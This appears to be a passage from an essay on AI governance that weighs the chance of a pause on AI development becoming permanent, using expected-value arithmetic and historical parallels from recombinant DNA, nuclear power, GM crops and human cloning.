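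In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds this fear hard to understand. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, and compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and expects most badly designed rules to do nothing worse than slow AI down.

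wolajacy's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one, because computing would go on getting cheaper. Suppose investors cut their spending on AI to a hundredth and the price of computing halves every two years. The smaller budget would buy as much computing power as the old one after about 13 years. At a hazard of 0.08% a year, those years would lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. For someone aged 80 they would probably be the rest of their life.

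The fear of an AI winter is also hard to reconcile with the fear of an overhang. Unused chips pile up during a pause only if companies keep buying them, which means they expect to resume development. If investors fled, there would be few unused chips to cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Better algorithms could still accumulate in either case, but a critic can't count the full harm of both dangers against the same pause.

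Grace's argument works only if a pause is quite unlikely to become permanent. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and falls by 5% a year, so that a five-year pause lowers it to 15.6%. If a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 5%. If the risk starts at 50%, that limit rises to 18%. The limit also rises if a permanent ban is less bad than extinction, as it would be for most people, since they could go on living much as they do now. With a 20% risk and a ban half as bad as extinction, the limit is 13%. Grace and wolajacy therefore disagree partly about politics and partly about how bad a world without superintelligence would be.

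The ban on Claude Fable is a small piece of evidence for Grace's view. It didn't end the product, since *AI #194* covers the release of Claude Fable 5.2 later the same year. But the ban wasn't much like a treaty, because the government acted against one company's model while the rest of the industry carried on.

### Nuclear power, modified crops and other restraints

Older technologies offer better evidence, and it is mixed. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California early the next year to agree on precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The research continued and later produced much of modern biotechnology. The scientists had a specific worry and knew what they needed to decide before resuming.

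The history of nuclear power gives less reason to expect a safety pause to end on time. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan switched off its reactors and began restarting them under stricter rules in 2015. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 it had before the accident were running again. Inspections, lawsuits and local opposition slowed the rest, although the government wanted them restarted. Germany went further and closed its last reactors in 2023.

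Genetically modified crops had a similar history in Europe. The European Union had a moratorium on approving new ones from the late 1990s until 2004, and two decades after it ended, the only modified crop farmers there grew was one type of maize. In the United States, more than 90% of the maize and soybeans that farmers plant are modified.

So a restraint can long outlast its original purpose, which counts against Grace's confidence. But none of these restraints stopped the technology worldwide. France kept its reactors, China built many more, and farmers in the Americas planted modified seeds while Europe refused them. Countries that held back also had substitutes, such as coal and wind power in Germany and ordinary seeds for European farmers. A government that gave up superintelligence might have no substitute for the military and economic power it expected, so it would feel more pressure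 to start again.

Bans on cloning human beings have lasted longer and spread more widely than bans on nuclear power and modified crops, perhaps because few people want to clone human beings. Many people want what advanced AI might bring, so a ban on it would probably face more opposition. But some countries could keep using nuclear power and modified crops because no treaty bound everyone. A worldwide pause on AI would allow no such exceptions, making it more likely to become permanent, while without worldwide agreement the work could move to another country. Negotiators could reduce the risk of permanence by setting an end date that takes effect unless governments vote to extend the pause, though companies could then plan to have their chips ready by that date.
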